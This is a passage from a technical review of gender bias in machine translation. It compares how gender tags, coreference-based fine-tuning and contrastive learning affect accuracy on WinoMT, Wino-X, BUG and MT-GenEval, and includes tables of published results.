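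|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7 / 14.4 | 89.0 / 1.7 | 81.5 / 11.1 |
| French | 48.6 / 11.8 | 81.5 / 2.8 | 74.4 / 10.1 |
| Latvian | 27.9 / 9.6 | 42.7 / 10.3 | 39.3 / 18.6 |
| Lithuanian | 38.0 / 6.5 | 52.8 / 4.0 | 47.2 / 5.1 |
| Russian | 32.3 / 14.1 | 55.9 / 14.0 | 51.4 / 15.2 |

AllenNLP's mistakes lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 7.5 points and brought back much of the stereotype gap. In German, the correct annotations reduced ΔS from 14.4 to 1.7, but AllenNLP's reduced it only to 11.1, probably because AllenNLP itself links "she" to the nurse more often than to the developer. WinoBias, the source of most WinoMT sentences, was designed to expose this kind of error in coreference programs. RoBERTa's tags showed no such preference, so the choice of program matters. Stafanovičs and colleagues caution that ΔS is hard to compare between models that produce very different ratios of masculine to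 feminine forms. This caution applies less to German, where the ratio was 1 to 1 with correct annotations and 1.4 to 1 with AllenNLP.

General translation quality hardly suffered. When every word was tagged "unknown", BLEU did not differ significantly from the baseline except in Russian, where it fell by 0.4 points. But Stafanovičs and colleagues had to train each model on two copies of a corpus of 3.6 to 64.1 million sentence pairs, whereas Saunders and colleagues needed only a short fine-tuning run. For German, the two methods reached similar accuracy (81.5% and 79.9%) with automatic gender information, though Stafanovičs and colleagues started from a baseline that was 6.6 points better.

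Stafanovičs and colleagues did not check the second person in the sentence. Their models probably over-generalised less than those fine-tuned on sentences about one person. An ordinary sentence contains several nouns of different genders, so a model that applied one annotation to the whole sentence would often be wrong, as in V3. But the V2 result shows that a tag next to one noun can still affect others, so the effect on the second person needed testing.

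### A gender-neutral version of the test

Only 240 of WinoMT's sentences use "they". Saunders and colleagues therefore made a version with 1,826 sentences, all with "they", "them" or "their", to test translation for people who use neutral language. Because Spanish and German have no single accepted neutral form, the researchers invented placeholders for the article and the noun ending. In the Spanish for "the trainer", one placeholder replaces *el* or *la*, and another follows the stem *entrenador*. Users could later replace the placeholders with forms of their choice, such as the Spanish ending *-e*.

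They added neutral sentences to each fine-tuning set and put the placeholder forms into the lattices for rescoring. In the table, V1 to V4 have correct neutral tags in the test. Each cell gives accuracy, then ΔL2.

| Fine-tuning set | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2.7 / – | 4.2 / – |
| Handcrafted | 13.5 / 28.8 | 6.4 / 3.9 |
| V1 | 27.3 / 28.2 | 25.4 / 25.1 |
| V2 | 23.0 / 39.6 | 32.1 / 27.5 |
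| V3 | 20.2 / 18.7 | 38.8 / 10.0 |
| V4 | 19.4 / 4.4 | 56.5 / 0.7 |

The best accuracy was 56.5%, for V4 in Spanish. The baseline can't produce the placeholders, so it scores above zero only because of words such as "someone". Saunders and colleagues attribute the low scores to vocabulary. The fine-tuning sets leave out WinoMT's professions, and the models had never seen most of these nouns with the new ending.

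V3 worked less well with neutral tags than with masculine and feminine ones. In German, accuracy rose by 17.5 points and L2 by 18.7, so V3 applied the neutral form to the second person about as often as to the right one. V4 distinguished between the two people in both languages.

The test measures whether a model can learn an invented form from a few hundred sentences and apply it to the right person, not whether it can write natural neutral Spanish or German. Choosing a neutral form is also much easier than producing one. In 2021, Saunders and colleagues put one translation containing placeholders in each list of German candidates, and their selection program picked it in 92% of cases.

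In *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025), newer language models consistently produced the correct gendered forms when the source indicated a gender, but were still less accurate when the translation had to be neutral. They could often identify that a sentence called for a neutral translation and still fail to produce one.

In 2026, Manna and colleagues made another "they" version of WinoMT to count how often models chose masculine or feminine Italian nouns when the English no longer indicated the gender. Llama 2, a general language model, chose the masculine in 85.3% of the cases where the program found a gender. TowerInstruct, a version of Llama 2 trained further to follow translation instructions, did so in 75.2%.

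### Later measurements of the second person

Few later papers report L2 or anything like it. Choubey and colleagues added a new measure, ΔR, in 2021, but it too covers only the primary entity. Saunders and colleagues' 2021 paper reports accuracy and ΔG but not ΔL2. As late as 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* scored one noun per sentence.

Lee and colleagues are an exception. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, they scored gender for both people in the sentence after fine-tuning SMaLL-100, a multilingual translation model. The figures appear to be averages over ten target languages.

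| Fine-tuning method | Primary entity | Secondary entity | Change in primary | Change in secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 46.3 | 48.6 | – | – |
| Filtered self-training | 47.5 | 52.2 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| Handcrafted set | 55.2 | 59.0 | +8.9 | +10.4 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 67.4 | 72.7 | +21.1 | +24.1 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise the difference between the two people, which makes the effect look small because it is about 5 points or less for every method. The last column, which corresponds to ΔL2, shows that each method affected the second person more than the first. Their own method had the largest effect of this kind, probably because it assigns one gender to each whole training sentence and leaves out sentences with words of both genders.

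A largely overlapping group followed this up in 2024 in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. They measured how often the second person had the opposite gender to the pronoun. A model that ignored the pronoun when translating this person would score about 50%. The scores before and after fine-tuning NLLB-200 with the 2023 method were:

| From English into | Primary entity correct | Secondary entity has the opposite gender |
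|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.0 → 91.2 | 34.0 → 3.0 |
| French | 66.7 → 85.0 | 36.6 → 7.8 |
| Italian | 54.1 → 72.3 | 34.6 → 7.3 |

After fine-tuning, the Spanish translations almost never contained both a woman and a man. The model already tended to give the second person the pronoun's gender, and fine-tuning strengthened that tendency.

The same paper tested the equivalent of tags on ChatGPT 3.5 by stating people's genders in the instruction. When the researchers specified only the second person's gender, which was always the opposite of the pronoun's, the Spanish translations gave that person the correct gender in 93.9% of cases, but accuracy for the first person fell from 62.4% to 39.2%. When they specified both genders, accuracy was 84.3% for the first person and 91.1% for the second. As with tags, the model can apply a specified gender to the wrong person, and specifying both genders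 largely prevents this. The researchers also noticed that in a few WinoMT sentences the pronoun could refer to either person.

Manna and colleagues studied how newer models handle the second person by measuring attention, which indicates how much weight a model gives one word while producing another. In the two most responsive parts of the networks, the weight on "she" was 0.11 to 0.19 when the models translated the person it referred to, but only 0.01 to 0.04 when they translated the other person. This suggests the models can connect the pronoun to the right noun. However, the main measurement used only sentence pairs in which the models had translated both the "he" and the "she" version correctly, and Manna and colleagues didn't report which gender the models gave the second person in the translations.

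Counting masculine and feminine forms will not be enough to measure over-generalisation in ordinary text. *ConGA* (2026), which sets out guidelines for annotating the gender of each person in a text, found that two recent translation models mostly used the masculine for people whose gender the English did not specify. If a text mentions a man and a second person of unknown gender, a masculine form for the second person could come either from this default or from over-generalisation. Comparing the translation with that of the same text with the man changed to a woman, as ΔL2 does across WinoMT's sentences, would separate the two.

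## Fine-tuning on sentences that require coreference

Most researchers built their fine-tuning sets around gender, but in 2023 Yehudai and colleagues fine-tuned OPUS-MT on ordinary sentence pairs in which one expression refers back to another. They found these pairs with an English coreference system. Fine-tuning on the sentences that contained gendered pronouns raised accuracy on WinoMT by 2 to 7 points in five languages but did not raise it in Arabic. They also tested the models on sentences such as "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too small", which require coreference but mention no people. In French, training on sentences with "he" and "she" barely helped with these, but in German and Russian it helped about as much as training on broader data.

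### Agreement between noun and pronoun

In French, *valise* ("suitcase") is feminine and *trophée* ("trophy") is masculine. If the translation ends *elle était trop petite*, the suitcase was too small, and if it ends *il était trop petit*, the trophy was. The gender of the pronoun therefore shows which noun the model linked it to. Yehudai and colleagues based a measure on this, called target-side consistency:

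consistency = translations in which the noun and its pronoun have the same gender / all translations scored

Each English test sentence has a label showing which noun the pronoun refers to. As in WinoMT, a program finds the translations of both words and reads their gender. But it compares the two genders with each other, not with the gender of the English pronoun, so the measure also works for "it".

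Consistency is an upper bound on how often a model resolves coreference, because the pronoun and the noun can agree by accident. In a sentence about a battery and a suitcase, for example, both nouns are feminine in French, so *elle* agrees with the right one whichever noun the model linked it to. On WinoMT, the bound can be very loose. A model is perfectly consistent if it gives both people the pronoun's gender, as the models fine-tuned on the handcrafted set often did, or if it translates a female doctor as a man and "she" as "he".

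Yehudai and colleagues left out translations that had no pronoun showing the person's gender. French possessives, for example, agree with the thing possessed, and Spanish often drops the pronoun.

### Translation models and coreference systems compared

The sentences about things come from *Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021), a test derived from a large collection of English puzzles. Each sentence has two nouns and an "it" that refers to one of them. Emelin and Sennrich removed sentences in which "it" would stand for a person or animal, and kept only those whose two nouns differ in gender in the target language. This left 3,774 sentences for German, 2,988 for French and 2,238 for Russian. They come in pairs in which changing a word or two, such as "too large" to "too small", changes what "it" refers to. A model that always prefers the same pronoun therefore gets half of them right.

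Emelin and Sennrich gave nine translation models two translations of each sentence, with different pronouns, and checked which one each model assigned a higher probability. The correct translation received the higher probability in 49.6% to 51.1% of cases, which is chance level. Bilingual people who did the same task on a sample averaged 84% to 88% correct, depending on the language.

Yehudai and colleagues had translation systems generate their own translations and compared these systems with three English coreference systems. For coreference systems, the table gives the percentage of pronouns linked to the right noun. For translation systems, it gives consistency, averaged over six languages for WinoMT and three for Wino-X.

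| System | Type | WinoMT | Wino-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINGMESS | coreference | 83.7 | 58.7 |
| s2e | coreference | 81.7 | 60.8 |
| SpanBERT | coreference | 76.6 | 51.2 |
| mBART50 | translation | 70.5 | 46.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | translation | 66.0 | 40.2 |
| Google Translate | translation | 63.7 | 39.4 |
| OPUS-MT | translation | 59.3 | 38.8 |

On WinoMT, the coreference systems are clearly better on average than the translation systems, and the real gap is probably larger because consistency is an upper bound on the translation systems' performance. Two translation systems, Microsoft's (78.0) and mBART50 (77.7), beat the weakest coreference system, but only in German.

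The Wino-X scores are harder to interpret because translation systems often use a neutral pronoun that agrees with neither noun, and can therefore score below 50%. OPUS-MT wrote *cela* or *c'était* ("this", "it was") in 31% of its French translations, some of which a reader might accept. In German, 68% of its translations had a neutral pronoun such as *es*, although only 22% of the nouns were neuter. The coreference systems also did poorly on Wino-X, and SpanBERT scored close to chance.

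### Selecting the sentences and marking the links

Since the coreference systems did better, Yehudai and colleagues used one of them, s2e, to choose training data. They ran it on the English side of existing translations, taken from the European Parliament for German, Spanish and French and from the web for Russian, Hebrew and Arabic. From these they made two fine-tuning sets for each language:

- The broad set has every sentence in which s2e found at least two expressions for the same person or thing.
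- The gendered set is the part of the broad set in which one of those expressions is "he", "she" or another form of these pronouns.

These pairs keep their original wording and human translations, unlike gender-swapped data. Yehudai and colleagues didn't balance women and men. In the closest earlier experiment, Saunders and Byrne fine-tuned on unchanged training sentences with a gendered word. This raised accuracy only slightly, but those sentences didn't have to contain a pronoun.

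In a variant, they also put markers into the English text, one pair around "suitcase" and a matching pair around "it", to show that both refer to the same thing. Unlike the gender tags of Saunders and colleagues, these markers don't state a gender, so the model still has to take it from "she" and apply it to the marked noun. Sentences to be translated need markers too, which s2e adds automatically.

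### Gender accuracy in six languages

The table gives the size of each set and the accuracy on WinoMT before and after fine-tuning on the gendered set.

| From English into | Broad set | Gendered set | OPUS-MT | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 500,000 | 38,000 | 66.0 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Spanish | 744,000 | 50,000 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| French | 761,000 | 51,000 | 56.5 | 60.3 | 60.1 |
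| Russian | 149,000 | 19,000 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Hebrew | 1,100,000 | 265,000 | 56.6 | 60.9 | 63.5 |
| Arabic | 1,400,000 | 268,000 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 55.6 |

These gains are much smaller than the 14 to 19 points from the handcrafted set, although the original models differ. But general translation quality did not decline, and two automatic measures of it, BERTScore and COMET, rose very slightly. ΔG and ΔS each fell by 5 to 6 points on average.

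It is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing sentences with coreference, because Yehudai and colleagues report no model fine-tuned on randomly chosen sentences from the same sources. Such a control matters because random sentences alone raised German accuracy by 3.2 points in Choubey and colleagues' self-training experiment. The markers give better evidence that the models used the coreference links, since they added 3.5 points in German and 2.6 in Hebrew, and a model that simply gave everyone the pronoun's gender would have gained little from them. Neither accuracy nor consistency measures how the models translated the gender of the other person in the sentence.

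In Arabic, accuracy stayed the same without markers and fell by about four points with them. Errors by s2e can't be the main reason for the drop, because when Yehudai and colleagues used correct markers, Arabic consistency was 62.2%, below the 66.2% without any markers. The Arabic scores are also unreliable. Native speakers found that the program had incorrectly scored 26 of 100 Arabic translations and 21 of 100 Hebrew ones, but only 2 of 150 German ones.

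Consistency sometimes rose far more than accuracy. In Russian, consistency rose from 49.8% to 61.6% after fine-tuning on the gendered set, while accuracy rose by 2.2 points. If a model translates every "she" with a feminine pronoun, a noun that agrees with the pronoun also has the correct gender, so the two scores should rise together. The fine-tuned model may have changed some pronouns to match a noun of the wrong gender, much as Naik and colleagues' French models wrote *il* for "she". Or the difference may come from the translations that count towards accuracy but not consistency.

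OPUS-MT is small by current standards, with 68 million parameters. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, tested language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that developers had trained further for translation. These models translated both the "he" and the "she" version of a WinoMT sentence correctly in 33% to 87% of cases, depending on the model and language, compared with 10% to 24% for their base models. The further-trained models still mostly chose masculine forms when the English did not specify gender.

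### From "she" to "it"

If fine-tuning on "he" and "she" teaches a model coreference in general, it should also improve the translation of "it". Wino-X can test this because none of its sentences depend on a person's gender. The table gives consistency on Wino-X.

| Fine-tuning data | German | French | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OPUS-MT) | 37.4 | 35.3 | 43.6 |
| Gendered set | 41.2 | 37.0 | 45.0 |
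| Broad set | 42.7 | 41.0 | 44.0 |
| Broad set, markers from s2e | 44.1 | 42.6 | 45.5 |
| Broad set, correct markers | 44.7 | 45.8 | 50.5 |

In French, the gendered set raised consistency by 1.7 points and the broad set by 5.7. Yehudai and colleagues attribute such differences to how closely the training sentences match the test sentences, because only the broad set contains sentences like those in Wino-X. On WinoMT, where the pronouns are "he" and "she", the gendered set did better in French (68.3% consistency against 67.1%). It also did better in German and Spanish, although it was less than a tenth the size of the broad set.

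The other languages weaken this conclusion. In German, fine-tuning on the gendered set improved the Wino-X score by 3.8 points, compared with 5.3 for the broad set, and in Russian the gendered set did slightly better than the broad set. The French result could also be due to size, since the French broad set was 15 times larger than the gendered one. The improvement is therefore partly specific to the kind of pronoun in the training data, but some of it seems to carry over to other kinds.

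The improvement that carries over may not be in coreference, though. A model that has seen many translations with *il* and *elle* may use *cela* less often, which would raise consistency even if it chose between *il* and *elle* at random. Yehudai and colleagues don't report how often the fine-tuned models used neutral pronouns. They do report that, for the models trained on the broad set, the share of expected pronouns rose from 31.7% to 38.9% in French but fell from 37.0% to 35.0% in Russian, even though consistency in Russian had gone up slightly.

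Even correct markers raised consistency to only 45–51%. The markers identify the noun that "it" refers to, but the model must still use a gendered pronoun that agrees with the noun it chose in its translation. Some of the errors on Wino-X must therefore come from this later step.

Emelin and Sennrich had already found that a model can lose its preference for one gender without learning much coreference. Following Saunders and Byrne's approach, they fine-tuned translation models on part of Wino-X, where each pronoun gender is correct equally often for the same pair of nouns. The preference for particular pronoun genders fell by 71% in German and 73% in Russian, but accuracy at choosing between the two translations rose by at most 3.2 points. They then added a penalty to the training loss for giving a wrong pronoun a higher probability than the right one. With this penalty, accuracy rose from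 51% to 56% in German and from 51% to 59% in French, but the penalty made no difference in Russian.

Later evidence also suggests that such learning is narrow. In *You Are What You Train*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2025) varied how many training examples required context, including earlier sentences. They trained Towerbase, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on data with added Spanish examples in which context determines gender. Its accuracy on such cases rose by 21.5 points, but its accuracy on choosing the formal or informal "you" in Spanish rose by only 0.5 points. Choosing a form of "you" is not a coreference problem, so this is only indirect evidence about "she" and "it".

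### Real sentences without a competitor

WinoMT and Wino-X consist of sentences that people wrote as puzzles. To test on real sentences, Yehudai and colleagues used BUG, a dataset that Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky presented in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* (2021). They searched Wikipedia and medical research papers for 14 grammatical patterns that link an occupation to a pronoun, as in "an officer who distinguished himself", and found 108,419 sentences. People checked about 1,700 of them and judged 85% of the labels correct.

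Some wrong labels come from the limits of searching by grammar. In a sentence about a physician "who respects her autonomy", the program labelled the physician as female, but "her" refers to the patient. In "Hiei's captain ordered her crew to abandon ship", "her" could refer to the captain or the ship. Yehudai and colleagues used only the checked part of BUG.

On BUG, the translation systems seem to resolve coreference better than the dedicated coreference systems do. OPUS-MT's consistency averaged 82.5% over the six languages, while the best coreference system linked 74.6% of the pronouns correctly. mBART50 had the highest average of the translation systems on WinoMT but the lowest on BUG, at 75.4%.

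To find out why, Yehudai and colleagues examined the translations of 50 BUG sentences. In Hebrew, 45 of the translations had no competing person or thing that should have had a different gender, and in French, 33 had none. In "an officer who distinguished himself", for example, the pronoun can only refer to the officer. A model can translate such a sentence consistently by giving everything in it the same gender, without working out what the pronoun refers to.

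This also explains why markers made so little difference on BUG, since a marker can't help a model choose when there is only one candidate. Fine-tuning on the gendered set raised consistency by 1.4 to 4.3 points, depending on the language, but adding markers changed it by no more than half a point.

BUG can still reveal stereotypes and masculine defaults if one accounts for its imbalance. About 76% of its sentences have a masculine pronoun, so a system that translated everyone as masculine would score about 76% for gender accuracy. Levy and colleagues tested three translation models in eight languages, and only five of the 24 scores were higher. The models also relied more on stereotypes in sentences with several pronouns. Such sentences make up 35% of BUG, and those that mention a second person might provide a real test of coreference.

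Constructed puzzles can't replace such a test. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada and Cheung, 2024) compares the general language model Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) with the coreference system Maverick on English pronouns. On a classic set of puzzles like those in WinoMT, Llama got 82% right and Maverick 71%. On OntoGUM, a collection of real texts from several genres, Llama got 84% and Maverick 90%.

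## Transfer to other languages and to natural text

Nearly all the gains so far were measured on WinoMT, and most researchers tested their models only in the languages they had fine-tuned them on. In 2023, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one multilingual model on English-German data in four ways and tested it in twelve languages, using both WinoMT and sentences from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on the handcrafted set raised accuracy in German by 20.6 points on WinoMT but by only 4.0 on the Wikipedia sentences. In the other languages, accuracy rose by 7.7 points on WinoMT and 2.8 on Wikipedia. A new training method, gender-aware contrastive learning, raised accuracy far more on both tests, but a model loses no points on either test for giving everyone in the sentence the same gender.

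### Wikipedia sentences and their gender-swapped versions

The Wikipedia sentences come from *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a two-part test for translation from English into Arabic, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

In the counterfactual part, every sentence has a gender-swapped version. A program searched Wikipedia for passages with gendered words, and annotators kept those that mentioned at least one person of clear gender, nobody of the other gender, and no first names. The annotators then wrote the swapped versions by hand. "Her family moved to the midwest where she was educated" became "His family moved to the midwest where he was educated", and "nuns" later in the sentence became "monks". A French translation needs *éduquée* in one version and *éduqué* in the other. Professional translators translated the originals and then edited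 their translations to fit the swapped versions, so that the two references would differ only in gender. The test set has 300 such pairs, and the development set has another 2,400 sentences.

The contextual part has 1,100 sentences, each about one person with a profession. The sentence itself doesn't indicate the person's gender, but at least one of the two preceding sentences does. Women and men appear equally often in stereotypically female, stereotypically male and neutral professions.

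MT-GenEval's language is much more varied than WinoMT's. The German development data contain 6,604 different English words, compared with 1,883 in WinoMT.

### Scoring a translation of "the librarian"

One contextual example begins "Paul intervenes and overpowers him, but he wriggles free" and continues "The librarian is then run over by a car in front of the library". The scoring program has two Spanish references for the second sentence. The correct one has *El bibliotecario es luego atropellado*, and the reversed one has *La bibliotecaria es luego atropellada*. The program collects the words that occur only in the reversed reference:

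wrong-gender words = words in the reversed reference − words in the correct reference

The wrong-gender words in this example are *bibliotecaria* and *atropellada*. If the program ignores capital letters, it excludes the article *la*, because both references also contain *la biblioteca*, "the library". A translation counts as incorrect if it contains any of the wrong-gender words, and as correct otherwise.

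This rule needs no word alignment or morphological analyser, which caused many of WinoMT's scoring errors. But it can miss a gender error when the translation uses a synonym. A translation that called the man *la empleada de la biblioteca*, "the (female) library employee", would count as correct because it contains neither wrong-gender word.

In the counterfactual part, a pair counts as correct only if both translations pass. A system that translated everyone as masculine would therefore fail nearly every pair, except those that passed because of a synonym.

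Currey and colleagues compared the rule with professional translators' judgments on 600 contextual sentences, each translated by three commercial systems. The F-scores ranged from 0.80 in Hindi to 0.89 in Spanish. Currey and colleagues also tried to validate the counterfactual part this way, but the annotators disagreed too often. Lee and colleagues used the counterfactual part, so the published F-scores don't apply to their results.

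The commercial systems did poorly on the contextual sentences in 2022. Translators judged the gender correct in 50.5% to 61.3% of cases, depending on the system and language. A system that ignored the context would get about half right.

On the matched pairs, the same systems also had BLEU scores 9.6 points higher for the masculine versions than for the feminine ones, averaged over the eight languages. Wrong gender forms must account for some of this gap, but a German speaker who examined sentences with large gaps found that most of the translations also differed in parts unrelated to gender, which a gender score alone can't detect. For example, one of the researchers' own models got the gender right in both versions of a sentence, but translated "I wanted my father back" as *weil ich meinen Vater wollte*, "because I wanted my father", and the version about a mother as *weil ich meine Mutter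 pflegte*, "because I cared for my mother".

### Self-training and context on natural sentences

Currey and colleagues trained new models with data from Choubey and colleagues' filtered self-training, with contextual data, or with both. Each example in the contextual data consists of two consecutive sentences and their translations. The table gives accuracy on each part of the test.

| Training data | Contextual: German | French | Russian | Counterfactual: German | French | Russian |
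|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 | 66.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 79.7 |
| With context | 73.6 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 80.7 |
| With filtered self-training | 65.5 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 87.0 |
| With both | 77.1 | 68.8 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 91.0 |

On the counterfactual pairs, self-training gained 9.0 points in French and 7.3 in Russian but lost 0.7 in German. On WinoMT, its 9.9-point gain in German had been one of its best results. The models differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a method can do well on WinoMT and have no effect on natural sentences in the same language.

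The Russian gain is notable because Choubey and colleagues' human judge had seen no improvement in Russian. MT-GenEval also doesn't use the analyser that their filter shared with WinoMT's scorer. However, the Russian models had the lowest BLEU scores, about 7 to 10. A translation that shares few words with the references has little chance of containing a wrong-gender word, so many may have passed for that reason alone.

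The same leniency may explain why models given no context scored well above 50% on the contextual sentences. Currey and colleagues suggest instead that the models relied on words that correlate with gender but don't mark it.

Adding both kinds of data gave the best result in five of the six columns, even for the counterfactual pairs, which don't require context. Currey and colleagues suggest that the longer examples act as noise that keeps a model from overfitting.

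### Four ways of fine-tuning one model

Lee and colleagues started from SMaLL-100, a compact multilingual model derived from the larger M2M-100. They fine-tuned it from English into German with four methods:

- **Balanced sentences.** They took ordinary training sentences with words of only one gender, 415,401 masculine and 86,431 feminine, and reduced the masculine set to the size of the feminine one.
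- **Filtered self-training.** They used 1.8 million of the sentences that Choubey and colleagues' method produces, but fine-tuned on them instead of retraining the model.
- **The handcrafted set.** They used the 388 German sentences by Saunders and Byrne.
- **Gender-aware contrastive learning.** They used the same balanced sentences as in the first method, with an additional training loss.

For MT-GenEval, they replaced the original accuracy rule with a stricter one they call explicit accuracy. A translation must contain no wrong-gender words and must also contain the words that occur only in the correct reference. *La empleada de la biblioteca* would now fail, but so would the correct *el empleado de la biblioteca*, because neither contains the reference's *bibliotecario*.

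Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap between masculine and feminine. spBLEU, a version of BLEU that compares pieces of words, measures general quality on professionally translated sentences from FLORES-200.

| Test | Baseline | Balanced sentences | Filtered self-training | Handcrafted set | Contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT, German | 57.4 / 24.2 | 72.9 / 3.8 | 59.9 / 20.9 | 78.0 / −1.5 | 84.7 / −3.7 |
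| WinoMT, 9 other languages | 45.0 / 32.2 | 49.7 / 22.4 | 46.2 / 31.1 | 52.7 / 18.4 | 65.5 / 8.1 |
| MT-GenEval, German | 54.7 / 10.0 | 56.7 / 8.3 | 57.3 / 10.3 | 58.7 / 4.0 | 67.7 / −2.0 |
| MT-GenEval, 7 other languages | 42.3 / 27.1 | 44.1 / 23.9 | 41.9 / 27.2 | 45.1 / 22.4 | 56.2 / 12.9 |
| spBLEU, German | 36.0 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 35.8 | 36.0 |
| spBLEU, 11 other languages | 32.7 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 32.7 | 32.7 |

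(The paper defines ΔG on WinoMT as a difference in accuracy. That would make it equal to ΔR, but the two have very different values in the results, so the published ΔG is presumably the usual gap in F1.)

General translation quality hardly changed with any method. Contrastive learning had the highest accuracy on both tests. In German it gained 27.3 points on WinoMT and 13.0 on MT-GenEval, and in the other languages it gained 20.5 and 13.9. Self-training gained only 2.5 and 2.6 points in German and almost nothing in the other languages.

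The comparison favours contrastive learning in two ways. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and similar settings on that method, then used them for all four. They also used explicit accuracy on MT-GenEval's German development sentences to decide when to stop each training run, so the German MT-GenEval scores don't come from an entirely independent test.

The results for two of the older methods are also weak evidence about the original experiments. Lee and colleagues attribute the balanced sentences to Costa-jussà and de Jorge but didn't use the Wikipedia biographies. Self-training had little chance to work because training stopped after 1,900 steps of eight sentences each, less than 1% of the data. Choubey and colleagues gained 7.7 points on WinoMT when they fine-tuned their own German model.

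Lee and colleagues conclude that a small set focused on gender and occupations works better for multilingual models than the larger, more general sets. The swapped natural sentences of Naik and colleagues did slightly better than the handcrafted set in Spanish and Italian, but each contained a pronoun and a profession. The sentences' content may matter more than whether they were handcrafted.

### Comparing points on the two tests

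A percentage point on WinoMT is one sentence in a hundred with the right gender on one noun, while a point on MT-GenEval is apparently one pair in a hundred. Lee and colleagues don't say that they scored pairs, but every accuracy they publish for a single language on MT-GenEval is a multiple of 1/300, which fits the test's 300 pairs.

Scoring by pairs should make gains look larger. Suppose a model gets the gender right in every sentence about a man, and fine-tuning raises its accuracy on sentences about women from 60% to 80%. Overall accuracy rises by 10 points if scored by sentence (from 80% to 90%) and by 20 points if scored by pair (from 60% to 80%).

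Explicit accuracy can instead underestimate a model, because it gives no credit for a pair when the model uses a correct synonym. In German, the baseline passed 62.3% of the pairs under the original rule and 54.7% under the stricter one. Averaged over all eight languages, the figures were 57.9% and 43.8%.

In German, the gain on MT-GenEval was 48% of the gain on WinoMT for contrastive learning, 19% for the handcrafted set and 13% for the balanced sentences. A difference in units can't fully explain why the handcrafted set gained so much less on MT-GenEval than on WinoMT, because it would shrink every method's gain by the same factor. The handcrafted set and the balanced sentences therefore improved performance on WinoMT more than they improved the translation of gender in general.

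Part of the reason may be that the German baseline had less masculine bias to correct on the Wikipedia sentences, where its gap between men and women was 10.0 points. The handcrafted set reduced that gap to 4.0. The Wikipedia sentences often contain several cues, such as "her", "she" and "mother", whereas WinoMT sentences have a single pronoun. They also require participles and adjectives to agree in gender, while the handcrafted sentences train the model almost entirely on job titles.

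With 300 pairs, small differences are unreliable. The handcrafted set's 4.0-point difference in German amounts to 12 pairs, and self-training's 2.6-point difference to 8. The contrastive method's gain of 39 pairs is much harder to attribute to chance.

### From German to the other languages

Results differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The next table uses the original accuracy rule for MT-GenEval, since Lee and colleagues don't list explicit accuracy for each language. Each cell gives the accuracy of the baseline, the model fine-tuned on the handcrafted set and the model fine-tuned with contrastive learning. All fine-tuning was on German.

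| From English into | WinoMT | MT-GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| German | 57.4 / 78.0 / 84.8 | 62.3 / 66.7 / 76.0 |
| Spanish | 53.3 / 69.8 / 85.5 | 56.3 / 61.0 / 72.7 |
| French | 50.3 / 63.9 / 78.4 | 55.3 / 57.0 / 65.3 |
| Italian | 40.7 / 49.4 / 67.4 | 49.0 / 56.0 / 71.7 |
| Portuguese | – | 53.0 / 57.7 / 70.7 |
| Arabic | 45.6 / 51.6 / 66.1 | 65.7 / 70.7 / 85.3 |
| Hebrew | 47.7 / 51.5 / 64.3 | – |
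| Czech | 48.9 / 57.1 / 67.4 | – |
| Polish | 44.2 / 50.6 / 61.1 | – |
| Russian | 35.8 / 38.1 / 46.8 | 68.7 / 69.7 / 84.7 |
| Ukrainian | 38.8 / 42.3 / 52.5 | – |
| Hindi | – | 52.7 / 53.7 / 59.0 |

The 388 German sentences raised WinoMT accuracy in Spanish by 16.5 points, although the fine-tuning data contained no Spanish. Saunders and Byrne's own Spanish model had gained 19.0 points from the Spanish version of the set. The model fine-tuned on German must already have been able to produce many of the feminine Spanish nouns, and the German examples were enough to make it use them more often. In Russian, the gain was only 2.3 points.

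Contrastive learning raised Russian scores by 11.0 points on WinoMT and 16.0 on MT-GenEval. The large gap between the final scores, 46.8% and 84.7%, supports the suspicion that WinoMT's program scores Russian too low, though MT-GenEval's original rule is probably too lenient. Hindi improved least on MT-GenEval, and even after contrastive learning its accuracy was 31.3 points higher for men than for women.

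On the Wikipedia sentences, the handcrafted set produced gains of 4.7 to 7.0 points in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Arabic, compared with 4.4 in German. Changing the language therefore reduced the gain less than changing the kind of sentence did.

### How contrastive learning separates the genders

Lee and colleagues suspected that the errors begin in the encoder. If the vector for "doctor" is nearly the same in a sentence with "she" as in one with "he", the decoder has little reason to choose a feminine noun. Their method trains the encoder to make sentences about women and men more different:

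1. A program labels each English training sentence as feminine or masculine according to its gendered words. It leaves out sentences with words of both genders.
2. The encoder turns a sentence into one vector per token, and the program averages these into a single vector h for the whole sentence.
3. An additional loss rewards the model if h is similar to the vectors of other sentences with the same label and different from those with the opposite label.

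For one sentence, this loss is

L_GC = −Σ₊ log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(h, h*)/τ) ]

where

- sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors.
- h⁺ stands for a sentence in the same training batch with the same label. One of these is a second copy of the sentence itself, encoded with different parts of the network randomly switched off.
- h* stands for any of the compared sentences, with either label.
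- Σ₊ adds up the terms for all the sentences with the same label, while the Σ inside the brackets covers both labels.
- τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

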